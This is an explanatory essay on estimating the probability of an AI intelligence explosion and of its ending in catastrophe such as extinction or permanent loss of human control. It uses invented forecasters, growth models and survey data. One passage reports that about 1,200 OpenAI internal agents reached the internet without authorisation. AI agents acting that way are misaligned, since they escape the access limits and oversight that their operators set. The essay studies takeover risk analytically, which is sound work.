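# Estimating the probability of a technological Singularity and weighing its badness against its likelihood

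## What is being estimated and how the two probabilities combine

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. One way to estimate the danger is to multiply two probabilities. The first, p, is the probability that an explosion occurs by a stated date. The second, q, is the probability that such an explosion ends in catastrophe if it occurs. Their product, the explosion risk, is the probability that an explosion occurs by that date and ends in catastrophe.

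Specifying exactly which events the two probabilities refer to is harder than multiplying them, and a mistake there can make the estimate badly wrong before anyone has looked at the evidence.

### The explosion and the Singularity

The classic statement of the idea is the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable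 than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The paper covers both parts of the modern estimate, the chance of an intelligence explosion and the danger it would pose.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called the moment of change the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. He thought physical extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

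Here p is the probability of an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI improves AI. The Singularity is the transformation of the world that many people expect to follow. It is better to keep the two separate, because either could happen without the other. Vinge treated the runaway as the essence of the Singularity, and popular accounts often treat the two as the same. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, lists both terms among the names for a single event. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, note that even generally superhuman AI might not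 speed up technology much, because experiments take time, factories need specialised materials and regulators must give permission. In that case, an explosion would occur inside the data centres while the world outside changed slowly. Conversely, Vinge's own list of routes to the Singularity includes brain-computer interfaces and biological improvements to the human mind, neither of which requires AI to improve AI.

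In mathematics, "singularity" has a different meaning: a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Let A be AI capability. If A grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, and every doubling takes equally long. If it grows in proportion to A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three. These intervals add up to two years, so A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any finite time. If A grows in proportion to A × log(A), the doublings keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to become infinite. A forecaster can therefore give p a high value without believing in a mathematical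 singularity.

### Credence, conditional probability and expected loss

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.8 in an explosion by 2050 would be as willing to have a prize depend on the explosion as on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. A credence need not come from counting past cases, which matters here because there are no earlier explosions from which to calculate p.

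A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. Suppose a coastal town has a 30% chance of a severe storm this winter, and its engineers think the seawall would fail in 20% of severe storms. The 20% is conditional on the storm. Of 100 such winters, 30 would bring a storm, and the wall would fail in 6 of those 30. The chance of a storm that breaks the wall is thus 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This is the product rule, and for the explosion it reads:

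P(explosion and catastrophe) = P(explosion) × P(catastrophe given explosion) = p × q

The two probabilities can be multiplied even if the events are not independent, because q is the probability given that the explosion happens and so already accounts for any connection between them. Independence is required only when both probabilities are unconditional. The order of the condition does matter. The wall fails in 20% of storms, but if the wall has failed, the chance that there was a storm may be close to 100%.

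Expected loss is the probability of an outcome times the size of the loss if it happens. If a breach has a probability of 0.06 and would cost the town €50 million, the expected loss is 0.06 × €50 million, or €3 million. This figure is an average over the possible outcomes, not the loss in any actual winter, and is useful for decisions such as how much to spend on the wall.

Three invented forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cora, illustrate the arithmetic. For all three, both the explosion and the catastrophe must happen by the end of 2050 to count. The table lists their credences and then converts them to counts out of 1,000 equally likely futures.

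| | p | q | Explosion, then catastrophe | Explosion, no catastrophe | No explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.8 | 0.1 | 80 | 720 | 200 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 900 |
| Cora | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 500 |

Ada expects an explosion and thinks humanity will probably come through it. Ben doubts that there will be one but thinks it would very probably go badly. Their explosion risk is the same 8%, and anyone who asked only for that figure would take them for people who agree. Yet Ada thinks an explosion without catastrophe is 36 times as likely as Ben does. Cora sits between them on both questions and ends up at 25%, about three times higher than either. (The futures in the last column are not all safe, since AI could cause a catastrophe without an explosion. The product pq leaves that out.)

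If every catastrophe killed all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 640 million lives for Ada and for Ben, and 2 billion for Cora. As with the town, none of them predicts that number of deaths, because on that assumption either 8 billion people die from an explosion or none do.

The product rule extends to longer chains, and p is often a chain itself. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's story into three steps: (A) people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years, (B) those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, and (C) the world changes beyond recognition. Then

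P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could put P(A) and P(B given A) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and P(C given B) anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70%. The explosion is step B, so p is the product of the first two factors and would range from 1% to 81%. The formula also assumes that C can happen only through B. Vinge describes other routes to a Singularity, so the formula covers only one brought on by self-improving computers.

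A commenter on Nielsen's post pointed out that splitting a step into smaller ones can lower the estimate without any new evidence. If a forecaster splits the last step in two and gives each part the same range of 0.2 to 0.9, their combined range falls to between 0.04 and 0.81. Nielsen replied that the probabilities of the smaller steps must multiply to that of the original step. A forecaster who adds more steps should therefore give most of them higher probabilities.

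### What counts as an explosion

The published definitions disagree about what has to speed up and by how much. In the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked respondents how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

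That question is about the acceleration of technology in general, which is closer to the Singularity than to the explosion. An answer to it is not yet a value for p, because it has no calendar date and is conditional on machines already being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, much like Nielsen's P(B given A). To get a probability for 2050, a forecaster would still have to multiply by the chance that such machines exist early enough. Timing also makes a large difference within the survey. On a companion question about a dramatic rise in the pace of global technology, the median answer went from 20% for two years after such machines arrive to 80% for thirty years after.

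Chan and colleagues define an explosion as AI progress so fast that advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. This is closer to what p should measure, but it covers a wide range of speeds, including both a fourfold speed-up (two years of progress in six months) and a thirtyfold one (five years in two months). They acknowledge in a note that a precise test for an explosion remains future work. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses an even looser description, in which AI progress accelerates and capabilities rise rapidly, and gives no figure.

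The estimated probability depends heavily on the threshold. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what happens once AI systems have fully automated AI research. It gives a probability of about 60% that the explosion compresses more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten years into less than one. The two estimates describe the same process and differ by a factor of three only because the threshold is different.

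Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora settle on the lower of those two thresholds, so that an explosion means AI making more than three years of progress, at the pace of recent years, within twelve months. They still need a way to measure progress. One option is the computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that software improvements alone halve this requirement roughly every four and a half months. Three years at that rate is eight halvings, so the threshold would be a 256-fold gain within a year. But such a gain could come entirely from reducing the computing power needed for existing abilities, without adding new ones, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to weigh the two kinds of improvement. Some vagueness is acceptable as long as all three forecasters have the same thing in mind.

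### What counts as a catastrophe

Even extinction, seemingly the simplest definition of a catastrophe, needs qualification. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so only premature extinction can count. It is also unclear whether human extinction is the right event to look for. If intelligent, sentient successors took over and their lives went well, an impartial observer might see no catastrophe. Two forecasters could picture this same future, with AI systems as the successors, and disagree about whether to count it towards q.

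Extinction also leaves out many outcomes that worry people. Greaves's examples include a world in which a few survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule permanently. Grace and colleagues accordingly widened their question to extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The definition for Ada, Ben and Cora, human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future, is close to theirs. It does not cover the possibility, which Chan and colleagues also warn about, that a small group of people might use an explosion to seize lasting power, because some humans would still be in control.

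These choices can change q a lot even when a person's expectations about the future stay the same. Cora has 500 futures with an explosion. Suppose humanity dies out in 100 of them, survives but permanently loses control in another 150, and falls under a permanent human dictatorship in another 50. Her q is 0.2 if only extinction counts, 0.5 on the agreed definition, and 0.6 if the dictatorships count too. Her explosion risk is then 10%, 25% or 30%, respectively.

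Other people define a catastrophe by its scale. Grace and colleagues mention a survey of language researchers that asked about a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". A forecaster could also set a threshold number of deaths, say a billion. This is attractive because deaths can be counted, while permanence cannot be observed. Greaves notes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether it would last. But a death threshold covers different futures than a definition based on permanence. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would count even if the world recovered, while a bloodless and permanent takeover by AI systems would not.

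In ordinary speech, people blur these definitions. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) has extinction in its headline, but Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher it quotes, warned of an irreversible loss of control and added that "most people could die". Most people means more than 4 billion deaths, which is neither extinction nor, by itself, a loss of control. To get a q from the article, a reader would have to decide which of the three events it refers to.

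### One explosion and one deadline for both numbers

The product rule works only if p is the probability of the same explosion that q is conditional on. This matters because the danger plausibly depends on how fast capability rises. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that safeguards which might work during a gradual rise in capability, such as using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, could fail in a sudden one.

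Ada's numbers show what happens when the definitions come apart. She has 800 futures with an explosion by the three-year standard. In 200 of them it goes much further, with more than ten years of progress inside a year, and 50 of those 200 end in catastrophe. In the remaining 600 it stays below the ten-year line, and 30 end in catastrophe. Her q is therefore 0.25 for a very fast explosion and 0.05 for a milder one. Putting the two groups together gives back her original figure:

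(0.2 × 0.25) + (0.6 × 0.05) = 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08

A journalist asks Ada how likely an intelligence explosion is. She has the three-year standard in mind and says 0.8. He then asks how dangerous it would be if AI leapt more than a decade ahead within months, and she says 0.25. He multiplies the two and reports that Ada puts the chance of an explosion that ends in catastrophe at 20%, which is two and a half times her actual estimate. Both answers fairly stated her view, but the 0.25 applies only to very fast explosions, which she gives a 0.2 chance. He has also applied it to 600 futures in which she thinks the danger is far lower. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and multiply her p for a very fast explosion by her q for explosions in general. That gives 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, which is too low even for the very fast explosions alone.

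Using p and q for different dates causes the same kind of error. Ben gives an explosion by 2050 a probability of 0.1 and thinks it would end in catastrophe with probability 0.8, because nobody would be ready. Suppose he gives a further 0.3 to a first explosion between 2051 and 2100, and thinks that decades of extra safety research would lower q to 0.3 for that later explosion. His risk of catastrophe from an explosion by 2100 is (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.3), or 17%. Multiplying his p for 2100 (0.4) by his q for 2050 (0.8) would wrongly give 32%.

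The error is harder to notice when p and q come from different published sources, as they often do. The extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey had medians of 5% or 10%, but neither figure is an estimate of q. Grace and colleagues asked about future AI advances in general and did not tell respondents to assume an explosion, so the answers already allow for futures in which none occurs. If Cora thought that AI could cause a catastrophe only through an explosion, she would put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 25%. Someone who mistook that figure for her q and multiplied it by her p of 0.5 would get 12.5%, half of what she believes, because they would have allowed twice for the chance that no explosion occurs.

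## Estimating the chance of an intelligence explosion

Forecasters estimate p in three main ways. They split the event into conditions that must all hold, model the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, or survey people who work on AI. These methods often depend on one another. A growth model usually gives the chance of an explosion assuming AI can already do all the work of AI research. To get p, forecasters multiply that by the chance that AI reaches that point, which tends to come from a survey or somebody's forecast.

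### A chain of conditions

Nielsen estimates the probability p of an intelligence explosion by multiplying the chances of two steps, human-level computers and then rapid self-improvement. His widest range for p is 1% to 81%, though he regards both ends as extreme. For a more moderate person, he suggests 0.2 to 0.8 for each step, which puts p between 4% and 64%. The Singularity also requires a further step to a transformed world. He suggests 0.3 to 0.8 for that step, which puts the probability of the Singularity between 1% and 51%.

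He defends these ranges by asking what someone would have to know to go outside them. Giving human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving within a century would require an insight into how thought works that he believes nobody has. Giving it a 99% chance would require confidence that no unknown obstacle lies ahead and that civilisation will not suffer a major setback, which he thinks has at least a few percent chance of happening. People are bad at noticing when they lack this kind of knowledge. In a 1960 experiment he cites, subjects who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

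One commenter worried that this reasoning would assign a substantial probability to any strange claim about which people know little, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen replied that people know enough to judge a teapot orbiting Saturn very improbable, since few spacecraft have gone there and their weight tolerances are so tight that engineers would have noticed a teapot on board. That seems a fair answer, but his ranges still rest on a lack of good reasons either way, and there is much more evidence about both steps now than when he wrote, before 2011. The first step is also more likely to happen within his century-long horizon than by 2050.

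The philosopher David Chalmers built a similar chain in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), but used premises instead of probabilities. The first premise is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow. The third is that if that exists, it will be followed by AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create others, including disasters, unwillingness and deliberate prevention.

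The rider makes the conclusion conditional on nothing getting in the way, but p is not conditional on that. Suppose a forecaster gives an explosion a 0.6 chance absent defeaters, and thinks there is a one in four chance that a war, a treaty or the companies' own caution would delay it until after 2050. Her p is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. Defeaters are no longer purely hypothetical. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, some time after about 1,200 of its internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. A pause would greatly change p for 2050 if it lasted decades, but hardly at all if it lasted weeks.

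The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain in intelligence produces a smaller gain in design ability than the one before, the sequence could level off well short of an explosion. Argument alone cannot settle how fast the returns fall, but there is some data on it.

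### A model of the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a world where AI systems can already do every task in AI research. Its model holds hardware fixed, so all progress has to come from software: better algorithms, training methods, data, and tools built around the AI. This assumption makes an explosion harder to reach, since in reality companies would keep buying chips.

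Eth and Davidson start with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest ideas have been used. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before, all the doublings fit into eight months, at which point the toy software is infinitely efficient. Real software would reach physical limits before then.

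The general version has a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double the software once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But the workforce has meanwhile doubled, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the one before, is therefore

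2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1.

The table shows what this means for Ada, Ben and Cora's standard of three years of progress (eight doublings) within twelve months, assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months needed for the first eight doublings |
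|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

Progress speeds up only if r is above 1, and much of the discussion treats that as the threshold for an explosion. But p depends on whether eight doublings happen within a year. If the first doubling takes one month, any r above about 0.87 meets that standard, even if r is below 1 and progress slows the whole time. If the first doubling takes two months and r is 1, there are only six doublings a year, so the standard is never met. A forecaster who uses this model therefore needs to estimate both the starting speed and r.

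Forethought roughly estimates that this first doubling would take a month or two, compared with about six months at the current pace. The reason to expect a jump is the number of AI researchers that would become available. Training a frontier system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years perhaps millions. Chan and colleagues write that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. However, the first system to match human experts may need a great deal of computing power to run. If it had to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the jump would come later, as efficiency improved.

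### Evidence on r

Because r relates progress to effort, forecasters can estimate it from the work of human researchers before AI takes over that work. The most relevant estimate Forethought reports comes from the research group Epoch, which compared gains in the training efficiency of image-recognition systems with the number of researchers in the field. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale fits those three figures well and puts about 84% of the probability above 1.

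Even assuming full automation, the 84% figure can't be taken as the chance of an explosion. Researcher numbers are a crude measure of effort, since the average quality of researchers may have changed as the field grew. Image recognition is not the kind of AI most likely to automate research, although Forethought mentions a preliminary Epoch analysis in which r for language models was as high or higher. The estimate also concerns the computing power needed to train systems, whereas the feedback loop in the toy example depends on the computing power needed to run them. Epoch's central estimates for other fields, which Forethought considers less relevant, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. This spread shows that r is not guaranteed to be above 1 for software.

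Efficiency data may also understate r because they mostly miss new abilities, which have done more to make AI useful than making existing abilities more efficient. In the model, a new ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI workforce's total output as doubling its efficiency would. Nobody has a good way to measure that, so the size of the upward correction to r is unknown.

Forethought's later figure of about 60% for the three-year standard assumes full automation of AI research. To turn it into p, a forecaster must multiply by the chance that full automation arrives in time. Here is how the three forecasters might have reached their numbers:

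| | Full automation of AI research by 2050 | Explosion by 2050, given full automation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cora | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Ada used the share of the image-recognition curve that lies above 1, without adjustment. Cora used Forethought's figure. Ben thinks full automation by 2050 is as likely as not, so his low p comes mostly from doubting that the loop would run away once it started. One reason to doubt this is that researchers need computers to run their experiments on.

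### Whether computing power would be the bottleneck

AI researchers have to run experiments as well as think, but the model accounts only for the thinking. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would be competing for them, and might have to wait to run their experiments.

Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and computing power, and both start at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/computing power). Raising labour to 1,000 while computing power stays at 1 brings output to just under 2, and adding more labour can never raise it above 2. If the elasticity is 2, the formula becomes ((√labour + √computing power) ÷ 2)², and the same increase in labour raises output about 266 times. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore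 rules out a software explosion on a fixed set of chips unless something else changes, while at an elasticity of 2 the shortage of chips slows research without capping it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether labour can readily replace computing power in AI research. They fitted two versions of the economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing power in the baseline version, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of the largest models and so of the experiments that matter. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas at close to full scale.

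Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. In the first formula above, if each software doubling lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, effective computing power rises along with labour, and output is not stuck at 2. Algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. This is a good reply as long as the useful experiments stay the same size. If they have to grow with the models, the freed computing power goes into running bigger experiments instead of more of them, and the objection still holds. The point is unsettled, and it is probably the strongest reason for keeping the second factor in the table well below 0.84.

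Training time is a separate obstacle. Each new generation of AI could take months to train, regardless of how many researchers are available. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero, no matter how fast the improvements grow. This matters less for p than for a mathematical singularity. If a generation takes three months, four generations fit into a year, and each would have to be four times as efficient as the last to reach the 256-fold gain. That would be difficult but is mathematically possible.

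All of this assumes fixed hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 economic model, drops that assumption by letting research in one sector raise productivity in others. Automation can then offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, both through progress that spreads between research sectors and through higher output that pays for more research. A forecaster who thinks software progress alone would not cause an explosion could therefore still give p a substantial value, though an explosion that depends on new factories would probably be slower.

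### What researchers expect

The AI Impacts survey is the largest attempt to estimate p by asking researchers. Grace and colleagues ran it in late 2023, writing to people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% replied, and many of the questions went to random subsets of them. To assess the explosion argument, respondents rated how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technology more than tenfold. They chose among five bands, from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely". A majority gave the argument an about even or better chance of being broadly correct, as majorities had in earlier editions of the survey.

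Another part of the survey can supply the date missing from this answer. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Taking "about even" as 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.5, or roughly a 25% chance of an explosion by around 2050. The estimate should be slightly lower because the argument allows up to five years for the acceleration to show. But when the survey asked about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116. Using that date would make the first factor much lower for 2050. The survey also predates nearly all the figures on automated research that forecasters now debate.

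For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in academia, and the rest were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

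Participants could consider an explosion possible without expecting one, so this result does not show near-unanimous support for a high p. In sixteen of the interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven cited computing power as a limit and five cited data. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having the ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling which ideas are good, since AI systems can produce ideas in bulk. One doctoral student thought that models would struggle with this because most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and models tend to learn what is typical.

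Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched objections fail year after year. Sceptics answered that companies have investors to impress, and company researchers themselves acknowledged that believers are more likely to take jobs there. One participant said that raising the subject in academia risks being thought "a bit of a crackpot". Each group's opinions are therefore tied to where its members work, and averaging the two would not remove the problem. The study's methods add to it. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of their 25 participants through contacts and recommendations, and relied on one author to develop the categories for sorting the answers.

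akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. His forecast belongs in the first column of the forecasters' table because it covers the automation of AI research, which might not lead to an intelligence explosion. AI could take over all AI research and still progress no faster than before if the remaining problems were hard enough or the chips too few. Multiplying Clark's 0.6 by Cora's 0.6 for the second factor gives a 0.36 chance that automation arrives by the end of 2028 and leads to an explosion. Using Ben's 0.2 instead gives 0.12, which is already more than Ben's p for 2050, so Ben cannot accept Clark's forecast without changing one of his own numbers.

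### The laboratories' figures and the case against

The companies' own figures suggest that the first factor is rising. According to the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Stan also cites the paper for a rise in AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and for some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

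The companies reported these numbers themselves, and they gain from seeming to be ahead. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings behind the 26%. Writing code is also only part of research, and the interviewees expected another part to be hardest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that a system able to design and develop its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable. The Cambridge paper describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*. Chan and colleagues conclude only that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.

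The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have not produced strong enough evidence for it. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The density of transistors on computer chips has kept doubling, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

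The example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. That corresponds to an r of nearly 5, far above the threshold, even though people cite chips as a standard case of diminishing returns. Returns can fall a long way and the loop can still accelerate. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad needs returns to fall faster than the workforce grows, which the history of chips does not show.

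His better argument is that doubling some technical quantity may not increase intelligence much. Exponential growth in computing power, for instance, has brought only roughly linear gains in chess ratings. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses the same comparison to dispute Good's claim that self-improvement leads "unquestionably" to an explosion. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T is about T × log(T). This is only slightly faster than linear growth, so the machine keeps improving without an explosion. The author finds it very plausible that designing machines is like chess in this respect, though nobody can be sure, and puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

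This argument only partly applies to the model with r, which measures how much research the AI workforce can do, not intelligence on any other scale. A small improvement on a chess-like scale might still double the workforce's output. But the argument does bear on how an explosion is defined. If the 256-fold gain came only from making existing abilities cheaper, it would be an explosion by Ada, Ben and Cora's definition, but the sceptics would still have been right about intelligence.

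A newer objection is that the loop is currently too weak. The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from current data that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. In a simple model, each improvement in AI leads to another k times as large, so the total improvement is 1/(1 − k) times the original, and the loop sustains itself only when k reaches 1. If that requires a five- to tenfold increase, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the further improvements add 11% to 25% to the original one. Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration and argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. He still expects very fast progress, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing so too.

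People can easily talk past Naam because they mean different things by a self-improving AI. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, two economists complain that conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. They and seven other economists wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which works through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. Anthropic's 26% shows that AI contributes to building AI, but Naam could still be right that this contribution feeds back too weakly to keep itself going.

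If AI does some share of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, automating 26% of the work cuts the total time to 74%, a speed-up of 1.35. The speed-up is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. Someone who expects an explosion after full automation should therefore also expect a weak loop now, and Naam's estimate, if correct, should lower their p only slightly. It is stronger evidence against the view that the explosion has already begun. But if a few tasks resist automation for decades, the speed-up will stay modest even when AI does 90% of the work, and a steep rise in the automated share will have been a misleading sign of an explosion.

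### Evidence that should move p

An observation should raise p to the extent that it is more likely if an explosion is coming than if it is not. Cora starts at 0.5. She thinks Anthropic's 26% has a 0.8 chance of rising to 50% within the next year if an explosion is coming and a 0.6 chance if it is not, since companies will automate what they can in either case. Seeing that rise would move her estimate to (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.57.

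Now suppose software efficiency starts doubling every two months instead of every six, with no unusual growth in computing power. She gives that a 0.5 chance if an explosion is coming and 0.1 if not. Seeing it would raise her probability of an explosion to 0.83. If she looked for it over the same period and didn't find it, her probability should fall to 0.36. The pace of progress, relative to the effort and chips used, is much stronger evidence than the share of work that AI does.

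This is also where new evidence on r and the bottleneck would come from. If a laboratory's AI workforce grows tenfold while its stock of chips stays about the same, and software progress does not speed up, then either ideas are getting harder to find fast enough to offset the larger workforce, or a shortage of chips is limiting progress. Either explanation should lower p. If small experiments reliably predict what works at full scale, the strongest form of the bottleneck objection becomes much weaker. Shorter training runs for systems of equal ability would be evidence for a faster loop.

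Field and colleagues asked their participants what would change their minds. Participants in eight interviews mentioned progress in coding, and several pointed to the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own, for which METR has a standard measure. One researcher suggested marking on a calendar when AI could complete a 40-hour task, perhaps five doublings away. That milestone is now hard to measure, because METR said on its task-completion time horizons page, as of May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At least one system had already reached 16 hours. Other participants wanted to see AI discover new algorithms, train a model by itself, or make human researchers ten times as productive. Many participants doubted that AI could come up with good ideas, so a system that reliably chose better experiments than experienced researchers would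 be stronger evidence than another gain in coding.

Some developments would change p without being evidence about the technology. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and prepare international agreements to pace progress. If governments adopted and enforced such a limit, it would be one of Chalmers's defeaters. Ada could then cut her p to well below 0.8 and still be just as sure that r is above 1.

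## Estimating the chance that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe

To estimate q, a forecaster supposes that an intelligence explosion has happened and asks how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Doubts about whether AI can speed up its own development belong in p, not q. Ben, for example, expects the feedback loop to be too weak to cause an explosion, so to reach his q of 0.8 he had to suppose he was wrong and think through what would follow.

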